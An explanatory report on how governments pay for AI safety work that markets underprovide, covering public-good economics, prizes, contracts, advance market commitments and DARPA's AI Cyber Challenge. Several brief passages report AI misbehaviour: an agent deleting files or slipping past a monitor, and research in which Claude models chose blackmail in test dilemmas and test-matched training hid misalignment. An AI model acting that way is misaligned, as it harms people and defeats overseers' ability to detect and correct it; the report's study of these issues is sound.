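# How governments buy AI safety work that markets underprovide

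## What AI safety work do markets leave undone?

AI safety work is research, testing and engineering meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. The companies that build AI systems pay for a good deal of it, because customers avoid products that misbehave. Other safety work mainly helps people who will never pay the company that did it, so companies do less of it than its total benefit to society would justify. Economists call this shortfall underprovision. A government can respond by paying someone to do the work, doing it with its own staff, or bringing companies together in the hope that they will do it jointly.

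Governments already buy AI products on a large scale. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?*, the UK awarded 521 public AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, and US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024. When a ministry buys a chatbot for its benefits office, most of the gain stays with the ministry and the people it serves. But if it pays for a new way to detect deception in language models and publishes the method, every developer and every other government can use it for free, so the ministry needs a different reason to pay for safety work than for AI products.

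### Public goods and club goods

One person's use of a public good leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can shut out people who have not paid. A published safety method is an example. One member's use of a club good also leaves no less for the others, but the members can keep outsiders away. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, lists satellite networks and academic journals as club goods, and a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as public goods. It also describes private goods, such as an oil reserve, which one owner can fence off and use up, and common goods, such as ocean fish, which anyone can take and which run out.

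The same piece of work can be a different type of good depending on what its owner does with it. An incident report that companies share only within an industry body is a club good, but it becomes a public good if they post it on a public website. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the inputs to such work, including computing power, research money and specialist staff, are scarce and excludable like any private good, even where the knowledge they produce is free to all. Someone therefore has to pay for these inputs even though others share the benefit.

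How much of a public good is enough? A buyer of bread stops when the next loaf is worth no more to her than its price. With a public good everyone uses the same unit at once, so the value of one more unit is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. The economist Paul Samuelson set out the resulting condition in 1954:

MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q)

Here Q is the quantity produced, MBᵢ (marginal benefit) is what a little more would be worth to person or firm i, and MC (marginal cost) is what it would cost to produce. Society gains from further production as long as the left side is larger. Suppose another £1 million of safety testing would be worth £60,000 to each of ten firms and £900,000 to the public. The total benefit is £1.5 million, so the testing is worth doing. If the next £1 million brought everyone half as much, the total benefit would be £750,000, and the extra testing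 would not be worth doing. A firm acting alone would not fund even the first £1 million, because its own benefit would be only £60,000.

### The free-rider calculation

Many projects can't be built in part, so deciding whether to build one means comparing its total benefit with its total cost. For example, a safety tool might cost £10 million to build and be worth £2 million to each of ten firms and £30 million to the public.

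| | Firms gain £2m each | Firms gain £0.5m each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tool | £10m | £10m |
| Gain to the ten firms together | £20m | £5m |
| Gain to the public | £30m | £30m |
| Total gain | £50m | £35m |
| Would one firm pay alone? | No | No |
| Would a binding club of ten pay? | Yes | No |

In the first case, no firm builds the tool alone, because it would spend £10 million for a £2 million benefit. If a club bound all ten firms to pay £1 million each, every member would be £1 million better off.

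Without a binding agreement, the club faces a free-rider problem. Six firms could cover the cost at about £1.67 million each and still come out ahead, so each of the ten can hope to be among the four that pay nothing and still receive the full £2 million benefit. If enough firms hold out, nobody builds the tool. The club could restrict the tool to firms that pay, but this may also reduce the public's £30 million benefit, which was the larger part of the total.

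In the second case each firm gains only £0.5 million. The ten firms together would get £5 million back on a £10 million tool, so even a club that could fully bind its members would decline to fund it. Yet the tool is worth three and a half times its cost. For it to be built, at least £5 million has to come from someone acting for the public.

The two cases also call for different government action. In the first, a government might get the tool at almost no cost by making the club binding, and a £10 million contract would largely replace money the firms could have provided themselves. Economists would say the contract had low additionality, meaning that little of the result depended on it. In the second case, the tool would not be built without public money.

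Governments can free-ride too. If one country receives the whole £30 million benefit, its government gains by paying the full £10 million cost, even if no one else contributes. Blomquist and colleagues use Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position. If the same benefit is spread evenly over thirty countries, each government would receive £1 million for paying £10 million, so it has the same reason as the firms not to fund the work alone.

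### Who gains from which safety work

Nobody has figures like those in the table above for a real project, but it is often possible to say roughly who would get most of the benefit. That makes it much easier to predict who will pay.

Some safety work helps companies sell their models. A chatbot that insults customers or invents a refund policy loses business for its owner. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also made models more helpful, so companies hardly need government money to continue working on it.

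*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service bot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the access fee. Each business then decides whether to add its own safety training, and they compete for customers. Accidents cost the businesses money and become rarer with more safety training data. In the model, competition generally drives the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because its training helps all the businesses but its fees recover only part of what they gain. Something like the public-good problem can therefore appear within a single supply chain, even before counting harm to outsiders. The model covers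 only everyday errors that more data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risk, where the case for relying on customers' displeasure is much weaker.

Other safety work benefits the whole industry. Incident data is the clearest example. When one company's agent deletes a client's files or slips past a monitor, every other developer would like to know how. But each would rather read such reports than write them, since a report can bring embarrassment or a lawsuit. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, list safety incident reports among the data that companies hold and independent researchers cannot get, and warn that disclosing records from deployed systems may expose companies to liability. As in the £2 million case, a club would pay for the work if something held it together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that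 compulsory insurance could do this. If the law required AI firms to insure through a mutual (an insurer that its customers own), it would in effect enrol them in a joint venture on safety research, with no option to stay out and free-ride.

The remaining work mostly benefits people outside the company that would pay for it. One example is securing open-source software, which hospitals, banks and power companies rely on. Anyone may copy this software, and it often has no owner with money to maintain it. Other examples are alignment theory, the study of why a trained system would or would not pursue the goals its makers intended, and biological surveillance, such as testing wastewater for new pathogens. An AI company gets some benefit from each of these. It runs open-source code itself, and its reputation would suffer if its model helped somebody start an epidemic. But a company that paid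 for a national wastewater network would mainly protect people who are not its customers, partly against misuse of its rivals' models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that exploratory research has fixed, upfront costs while its results spill over to everybody, and concludes that public grants "remain essential" for such work.

Some projects fit into more than one group. Better interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) can improve oversight and also help engineers build stronger systems, an overlap that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They regard monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident-response plans as fairly easy to separate from progress in capability, and technical alignment research as much harder to separate. Companies are therefore willing to pay for some alignment work themselves. A government that funded this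 work might get little that companies would not have done anyway, and might speed up the technology it was worried about.

### The case that industry underinvests

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes one argument for public money in the foreword to a collection of project proposals. AI that writes software can find security holes for attackers or for defenders, and AI that speeds up biology can help to design a virus or to detect one. The amount of damage may depend on which ability matures first, and IFP sees no law of economics or computer science that guarantees defence will keep pace with attack. It grants that leading laboratories have some incentive to prevent misuse of their own models, but worries that this incentive could be tiny compared with the potential harm to the public.

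IFP was pitching projects, and its estimates of the field's size (about 2 per cent of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year, as of about 2025) are rough, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A laboratory can restrict what its own model will do, but it has far less reason to strengthen the hospital networks and water plants that somebody else's model might attack.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that companies have weak reasons to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many AI harms also fall on third parties, as when someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without their consent. Competition weakens these reasons further, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports insiders' view that the race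 may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Liability law could in principle close part of the gap without public spending. If courts made developers pay for the damage, the public's £30 million would appear in the firms' own accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as an open question, because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users, and victims may struggle to trace a harm to one design choice.

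How large is the shortfall? The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out what society ought to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a formula in which s is the share of national income that goes on reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and Jones puts it at a cautious 0.01. Jones sets the risk at a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the next two decades. US agencies value an average American's remaining life at $10 million, which is about 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8 per cent. In a fuller version, Jones ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions and no weight on future generations. Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was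 justified in 65 per cent of them, and the average was 8.1 per cent. The right amount was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right level of spending is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He described the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing, so it might as well race. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) goes further and calls the underinvestment "colossal".

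These calculations are more useful for showing that the benefits are enormous than for setting a budget. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so Jones has to assume a figure. "Mitigation" in the model also covers more than research, and the paper compares it with the output that countries gave up during Covid-19. Even if society should spend more than it does, any particular programme may not be worth its cost.

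Blomquist and colleagues are similarly guarded about whether AI safety is a global public good. They think much safety knowledge qualifies, and that markets may undersupply it for the usual free-rider reasons. But they also think the label could do harm, because calling safety everyone's responsibility may reduce the pressure on the few companies and states that build the most dangerous systems. A company that expects to have to give its safety results away may also produce fewer of them.

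### What the laboratories already pay for

AI companies already fund a great deal of safety research. Strauss and colleagues counted 2,157 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 383, about 18 per cent, as work on safety and reliability. The figure for six leading American universities was 795 of 6,104, or 13 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly for technical research.

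Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At that rate, two companies with $1 billion each of research compute would together spend more on safety than IFP's $100 million for the whole field. Still, 6 per cent looks low compared with what people have promised or demanded. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligence, and that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) likened investment in safety roles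 to "a rounding error" beside spending on more powerful systems. None of these percentages is very firm because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable.

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were about making better use of human feedback, 24 per cent about interpretability, 13 per cent about robustness to unusual inputs and 11 per cent about safety evaluations. They then asked whether work in each area would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Three areas had few or no papers, and companies' incentives to work on them were unlikely to grow: "model organisms" (small, deliberately misaligned models used to test safety techniques), the risks that arise when many AI systems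 interact, and systems that are safe by design, for instance through formal proof.

That map is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished work, and the companies have since broadened their efforts. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was crediting companies with monitoring their models' written reasoning and with provisions against loss of control, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Its reviewers still judged these measures inadequate for a sufficiently capable system, and existential safety was the industry's weakest category. The institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, so its standards are demanding.

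A second gap is research on AI systems after release. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial use, persuasion, misinformation or made-up answers. The share for universities was only 6 per cent, which suggests that profit does not fully explain the gap. Academics lack the logs that would show how deployed systems behave, so a grant will not help them much unless it includes access to data.

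Neither count was designed to include the work that benefits outsiders most. Delaney and colleagues expressly exclude using AI to strengthen society's defences, including those against AI-enabled cyberattacks. A laboratory could spend a third of its budget making its own models safe without making the open-source code in a hospital's network any more secure.

### How a government can pay

Governments can get this work done in several ways. Under a contract, a supplier agrees to deliver work the buyer has described. A grant supports a research project whose outcome nobody can promise. A prize goes to whoever best meets a published goal. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it to a stated standard. A government laboratory does the work with public employees. A partnership forum is a standing body where companies, governments or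 researchers cooperate voluntarily, with no contracted deliverable.

Grants are push funding, which pays for effort before anyone knows the result, while prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding, which pays only for success. A forum costs the government least. It resembles the club in the worked example, except that its members aren't bound to contribute, so it is most likely to work where each member gains a lot from the shared work and can see whether the others are contributing. If the members' combined gains are less than the cost, as in the £0.5 million case, they would have no commercial reason to pay even if all of them kept their word.

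## How does the method of payment change what a government gets?

Suppose a government wants a detector that warns people when an AI agent is lying to them, but no company would earn enough from one to justify building it. The government could fund researchers with ideas about deception, order a detector from a supplier, offer a reward for one that works, promise to buy copies, or invite AI companies to develop one together. Any of these could produce the same detector, but they differ in who chooses the approach, who loses money if it fails, and what the government has to check before it pays.

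*Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) argues that no single mechanism is best for supporting research, and that comparisons only make sense within a particular creative environment. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) is a classic comparison of patents, prizes and research contracts. *Prizes vs Patents*, a summary of this literature, concludes from it that the best choice depends on what the sponsor knows. A government that can describe the deception detector it wants but doesn't know who could build it needs a different arrangement from one that only knows it is worried about deception.

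### Five ways to get the same detector

These are the usual terms, though governments can vary them.

| | Who picks the project? | Who bears the risk of failure? | When does money move? | What must someone verify? | Who owns the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Researchers propose, the funder selects | The funder | Before and during the work | That the team did the research | Usually the researchers, who publish it |
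| Contract for a deliverable | The government | The supplier at a fixed price, the government if it covers costs | At milestones or on delivery | That the product meets the specification | Whoever the contract names |
| Prize | The government sets the goal, teams choose the method | The teams | After somebody wins | Which entry met the goal best | Usually the winner, unless the rules require release |
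| Advance market commitment | The government sets the standard, companies choose the product | The companies | As customers buy units | That the product meets the standard, and how many units sold | The company, often under a price cap |
| Voluntary forum | The members, by agreement | Whichever members did the work | When members choose to contribute | Nothing, unless members agree otherwise | The members, or whoever did the work |

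To award grants, a funder calls for proposals, reviewers rank them, and the winners receive their money in instalments whether or not the idea works. The funder can't easily tell bad luck from lack of effort, so it relies on researchers wanting a good reputation and another grant. But a grant lets a team switch to a better idea if it finds one halfway through.

With a contract, the government writes a specification. It might ask for a detector that catches 95 per cent of lies in a set of test conversations and raises false alarms in no more than 1 per cent of honest ones. Suppliers bid, and the government pays the winner when the detector passes. This suits a buyer who knows what a good detector looks like. If the supplier discovers that the test conversations miss the most dangerous kind of lie, it has no duty to address the gap and may need a new contract to do so.

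### The price of a prize

A prize lets the government avoid choosing a supplier, but the prize has to be much larger than one team's costs. Say seven equally good teams would each spend £1 million on a detector, and there is a 70 per cent chance that somebody succeeds. Judges choose the best if several do. Each team has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so a team that cares only about its average return will enter if a tenth of the prize covers its costs:

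Prize = cost per team / chance of winning = £1m / 0.10 = £10m

Expected payout = chance that somebody wins × prize = 0.70 × £10m = £7m

Seven grants of £1 million would also cost £7 million. The amounts are equal because, if the teams just break even on average, the government covers all their costs on average, including those of the losers. Halving the chance of success to 35 per cent would double the necessary prize to £20 million and leave the expected payout at £7 million.

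| | Seven £1m grants | One £10m prize |
|---|---|---|
| Government's bill if somebody succeeds (70%) | £7m | £10m |
| Government's bill if nobody succeeds (30%) | £7m | Nothing |
| Result for the winning team | Covers its costs | £9m profit |
| Result for each losing team | Covers its costs | £1m loss |

Under the prize, at least six of the seven teams lose £1 million each. A large technology company could absorb that loss, but a university group or a small start-up might be unable to enter, however good its idea. Teams that can afford to enter may still want compensation for the risk. If each insists on an average return of £1.2 million, the prize has to be £12 million and the expected payout rises to £8.4 million.

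The grants match the prize only if the government picks the right seven teams. Researchers often know more than a funder about whether their ideas will work, and teams with poor prospects have a reason to stay out of a contest that pays only for success. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, give this as an advantage of pull funding, though they see such funding as a supplement to direct research support.

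A larger prize can also attract too many teams. Suppose an eighth team would spend £1 million on research and raise the overall chance of success from 70 to 72 per cent, leaving each team with a 9 per cent chance of winning. With a £10 million prize, the eighth team would stay out because its average winnings would be only £900,000. With a £12 million prize, it would expect £1.08 million and enter. Most of its chance of winning would come at the expense of the other seven teams, and the overall chance of success would rise by only two percentage points. The extra £1 million of research would be worthwhile only if a working detector were worth more than £50 million.

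Governments can also combine advance payments with a prize. Paying half of each team's costs in advance would reduce the necessary prize to £5 million and the most a team could lose to £500,000, while the expected bill would stay at £7 million. But the government would then have to decide which teams should get the advance.

A government can also reward a good idea with further work. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) studies a buyer who can't verify research effort and doesn't know what it will cost to put the idea into practice. In the paper's best design, the buyer relies mainly on a follow-on contract, with a cash prize as a supplement. The buyer favours the inventor for the follow-on work if the idea is valuable enough, and handicaps the inventor otherwise. This could work for a detector that a government wants to install in its own offices.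 It offers less to somebody who proves a theorem about deception, because there may be nothing further to build.

### What contracts leave out

Contracts are incomplete when the parties can't describe in advance everything that matters. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used this idea to ask when a government should provide a service itself, with prisons as their main example. In their model, whoever runs the service can put effort into cutting costs or into improving quality, and the contract covers neither:

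Value to society = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

Cost of the service = C₀ − c(e)

Here e is effort spent on cutting costs, which saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). Effort spent on improving quality is i, and β(i) is the value of the improvement net of its cost. B₀ and C₀ are the value and cost of the basic service. A contractor weighs the saving c(e) against the effort it takes, but ignores the loss of quality b(e), which falls on society.

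A government might hire a company to test AI models for dangerous abilities, under a contract that states how many tests to run and when to report. The company could spend £100,000 redesigning the tests to need fewer experts, which would save £120,000 but make the results worth £50,000 less to the public. The company would go ahead and gain £20,000 without breaching the contract, while society as a whole would lose £30,000.

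A public employee would be less tempted, because she would need the government's approval for the change and would receive only part of the saving. But she would also have less reason to improve the tests. Say an improvement takes £100,000 of effort and is worth £240,000. The contractor can negotiate a price for it and, if the two sides split the gain equally, receives £120,000, which covers the effort. If the government could carry out half of the employee's idea without her, she could bargain only over the other half and would receive £60,000, so she wouldn't make the effort.

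Hart and colleagues conclude that private contractors generally provide services more cheaply than government does, but the quality can be better or worse. The case for doing the work in-house is stronger the more that cutting costs damages quality the contract can't protect. Competition between contractors usually strengthens the case for contracting out.

Hart and colleagues also assume in their model that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. That may be too optimistic for AI safety. Dismissing the one biologist who would have noticed that an AI model gives useful advice on pathogens saves a salary but could do far more damage than that. Safety testing also repeatedly runs into situations the contract doesn't cover, such as a new kind of model halfway through the year. Somebody then has to decide what to test, and Hart and colleagues argue that this power, which they call residual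 control, is the fundamental difference between public and private provision.

### Paying for the measurable part

A government might try to solve this by paying for results it can count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this can make things worse. Its best-known example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of this expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, how burdensome the teacher finds her work depends on her total effort, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others.

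The harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive should be for the measurable one. Sometimes a fixed wage is best even when one task can be measured well. For the same reason, it can be better to reimburse a supplier's costs, because the supplier then gains less by skimping on quality. Employers can also put measurable and unmeasurable tasks into separate jobs, with strong incentives only for the measurable ones. For example, a government laboratory could pay contractors for each completed test run and pay fixed salaries to the staff who decide what to test.

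A government could pay for each point of improvement on a safety benchmark. Research at Anthropic, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), shows what it might get. The researchers tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmail. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well cut its rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and more data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

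Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A model trained instead on examples of advising people about their own ethical dilemmas did as well on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and behaved better on a broader assessment. A government paying per point on the original test would have paid the same for both models. The advice data might have been cheaper to use, but somebody had to think of it first, and the researchers describe training on scenarios like the test as the obvious first step.

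*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this general problem Goodhart's law: when a metric becomes a target, people optimise for it and lose sight of what it was meant to measure. The government could keep some tests secret and pay only for improvement on those. These tests would need to cover the harms it cared about, and it would have to replace them as suppliers learned what they contained.

Paying for each reported bug has a different weakness, because it can attract poor reports. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program for transferring data with perhaps thirty billion installations. His posts, including *The pressure*, describe a bounty programme that began in 2019 and paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15 per cent of submissions were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent as people sent in poor reports written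 with AI, and curl ended the rewards in January 2026.

In the prize calculation, the £1 million cost of entry kept weak teams out. But with AI, a bug report can cost almost nothing to write, so even a 1 per cent chance of a $500 reward may be worth pursuing. The bounty pays nothing for a false report, but the maintainers still have to read it. They read about seven reports for each vulnerability they find when 15 per cent of reports are real, and twenty when only 5 per cent are.

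In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reports that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and nearly all involved AI. Removing the rewards may have helped, but the AI tools had also improved, and maintainers of many other projects saw a similar change. Other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Node, had not seen curl's rise in reports over the previous year, so the rewards alone can't explain that rise.

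By the time he wrote *The pressure*, Stenberg was receiving more than one good report a day and spending most of his time checking claims, writing patches and preparing public warnings. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused its payouts. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the bounty platform HackerOne attributed the pause to a shift in the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. A government that started paying for each bug now would be buying more reports when maintainers already have too many.

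Google now wants bug reports with concrete proof and, ideally, a suggested fix, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. In October it suspended rewards for most reports of flaws in its own open-source software until 2027, because it was receiving more automated submissions and the vast majority were invalid. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, notes that Google pointed researchers to its other programmes, including one that rewards patches. Paying for a patch that maintainers accept is closer to paying for security, though it still favours flaws that are easy to fix. Curl also considered charging people to submit reports, but Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

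### Promising to buy

An advance market commitment deals with a problem that arises after an invention succeeds. Suppose a vaccine costs £100 million to develop and £2 a dose to make. A government wants 50 million doses and values them at £5 each, so the doses would be worth £150 million more than they cost to make, enough to justify the research. But once the company has spent the £100 million, it will accept any price above £2 rather than sell nothing. If the two sides split the gain, the price is £3.50 and the company earns £75 million above its production costs. That is too little to cover its research, so a company that foresees this won't develop the vaccine.

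Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) proposes solving it with a fund that a donor sets aside before the company invests. The donor then adds a fixed subsidy to each unit customers buy until the fund runs out. In the example, a £110 million fund could add £2.20 to a price of £2. The company would earn £10 million after its research costs, and the government would pay £210 million in all for doses it valued at £250 million. The original design also required the company to keep its price low after the fund ran out.

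The donor's promise has to be binding, so in the model the donor locks the fund in an account that it can't use for anything else. If the donor could spend the money elsewhere, the original design would give the company no incentive to invest, because the two sides would bargain again after the research was done.

A company paid from a fixed fund may also produce too little. A monopolist that builds a bigger factory receives the same total subsidy, but sooner. If the unspent money earns interest, the company loses nothing by waiting, so the commitment gives it no reason to expand. Kremer and colleagues recommend tying a company's share of the fund to the amount it agrees to supply. This link matters for products such as secure chips, but much less for software that anyone can copy at almost no cost.

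Somebody has to write down what counts as an acceptable product before any of this can work. That is easier for a vaccine in late trials than for one nobody has invented, because the buyer knows more about what the product will be like. Companies close to finishing a product also have a reason to lobby for a standard that fits their own and excludes their rivals'.

A product can meet even a careful standard and still be of little use. Kremer and colleagues therefore want customers to pay a small part of the price. If nobody thinks the product is worth even that much, nobody buys it and the fund pays nothing. In the AI example, hospitals might pay a tenth of the price of a lie detector that had passed the government's tests. This check is less reliable for safety products that mostly benefit people other than the buyer. A hospital might refuse to buy an excellent detector because it would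 receive little of the benefit itself.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a version for AI systems that do research, in which funders issue the commitments as "programmable bounties". Software could then release payments quickly and cheaply, but somebody would still have to turn the goal into a test that a program can run. A research system might optimise for that test as readily as a contractor would. Other safety work has no units to sell. If a researcher publishes a better theory of why models deceive people, everyone can read it for free, so a per-sale subsidy would pay nothing.

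### What a forum can fix

A forum can help when companies would all gain from doing the same thing and only need to agree on what it is. Suppose ten AI companies each use a different format for incident reports. Switching to a common format would cost each company £100,000 and would save it £300,000 only if the others switched too, so no company wants to go first. Once they have all switched, none would gain by switching back, so a meeting to choose the format may be enough.

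Forums can also spread information. Without it, two companies may build the same test or repeat an experiment that failed elsewhere. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of AI scientists from several regions, identifies areas where competing companies and countries have reasons to cooperate. Forum members are more likely to share what they know in those areas than to share information that would help a rival build a better product.

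A shared detector is harder to fund because of the free-rider problem. Meetings may embarrass a company that contributes nothing, but they don't remove its incentive to let others pay.

A membership fee can remove that reason if the forum keeps non-members from using the detector, but hospitals and small developers outside the forum would then lose access too. A government could pay the members to release the detector to everyone, and it would then be buying safety work again.

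Ten companies could instead agree to pay £1 million each for a £10 million detector, but only if all ten sign. Each would then know that refusing would stop the project. But if only nine sign, they could still build the detector for about £1.1 million each and gain more than they spend. If the tenth company expects them to do that, it can refuse to sign.

A binding duty to pay money is easier to enforce than a binding duty to put in effort. Anyone can check whether a member has paid its fee, but a member required to share incident reports could file dozens of trivial ones and leave out the one that mattered.

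A law can prevent opting out, as the compulsory mutual insurance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* would. Lawmakers could instead require insurers to provide the cover through a joint association and fund the research together. Either way, the research would be closely related to the products that the insurance covers. An insurer has little reason to pay for speculative work on entirely new kinds of AI system if that work would not reduce claims from the systems its customers already run.

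## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge deliver?

The US government has tried to make open-source software more secure by offering a prize. From 2023 to 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. According to Defense One (2024), the reasoning was that the open-source community has too few resources for such widely used code.

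DARPA had held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs attacked and defended simplified software on a purpose-built operating system. In *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, describes the earlier contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. The newer contest used real programs written in C and Java, and teams could build their systems around large language models. DARPA wanted people to keep using the tools after the contest, so it required the finalists to publish theirs as open source.

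### How DARPA spent the prize money

DARPA (2023) launched the contest in August with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a membership body within the Linux Foundation, advised on the challenges. The original plan was to send up to five teams to the final, but in December DARPA (2023) raised the number to seven and promised each team $2 million.

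DARPA replaced an earlier "Funded Track" with a track for small businesses, according to the revision history in its *AIxCC Rules v5* (2024). Through the new track, it gave seven companies $1 million each in March, five months before the semifinal, to help them compete (DARPA, 2024).

| Payment | Date | Amount | What earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business awards | March 2024 | $1m to each of seven companies | Selection by DARPA, before any system had competed |
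| Semifinal prizes | August 2024 | $2m to each of seven teams | A score in the top seven |
| Final prizes | August 2025 | $4m, $3m and $1.5m | First, second and third place |
| Bonus for real-world use | By March 2026 | $0.83m of a possible $1.4m | Finding and fixing flaws in important software |

The first three rows add up to $29.5 million, the total DARPA advertised. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts the prize money at $30.5 million, which is close to the total with the bonus included. Part of the money came from the health research agency ARPA-H, which joined in March 2024. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the agency committed $20 million to the prizes and to helping teams put their systems to use. None of these figures includes the cost of running the contest, which involved more than 100 organisations over two years.

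DARPA therefore handed out $21 million, or 71 per cent of the prize money, before the final began. Finalists kept their $2 million even if they did badly in the final. This resembles the mix of advance payments and a prize described in the previous section, and the semifinal scores mostly decided who got the advance. It was still hard to make money from the contest. *SoK*, a study of the whole competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counts 42 entrants, so at least 28 teams received nothing.

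In the semifinal, the teams' systems examined five well-known programs, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite, after experts had planted flaws in their code. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15, and found one real bug in SQLite.

The AI companies made a fairly small financial contribution. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per finalist. Together, they gave just over $1 million. In the final, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model use.

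### What earned points

The scored round of the final lasted about 143 hours. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could not intervene once they had installed their systems on the competition's servers. The organisers sent each system a series of challenges. Some required it to search a whole program within 12 hours, and others to check a set of recent changes within six.

A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw existed by making the program crash or misbehave, up to 6 for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program, and up to 1 for correctly judging whether another tool's warning was genuine. It could also earn up to 7 points for a "bundle" that linked a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw, but it lost points if a link was wrong.

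Proofs, patches and judgements fell steadily in value, to half by the deadline. The organisers then adjusted the total for accuracy:

Score for a challenge = M × (proofs + patches + judgements + bundles)

M = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Suppose a system submits a proof and a working patch three hours into a 12-hour challenge. Each is worth 87.5 per cent of its full value, so the proof earns 1.75 points and the patch 5.25. Linking them correctly adds half their sum, 3.5 points, for a total of 10.5. Linking the proof to the wrong patch would subtract 3.5 points instead. If half of the system's submissions on the challenge were inaccurate, M would be 0.94 and the total would fall from 10.5 points to 9.8.

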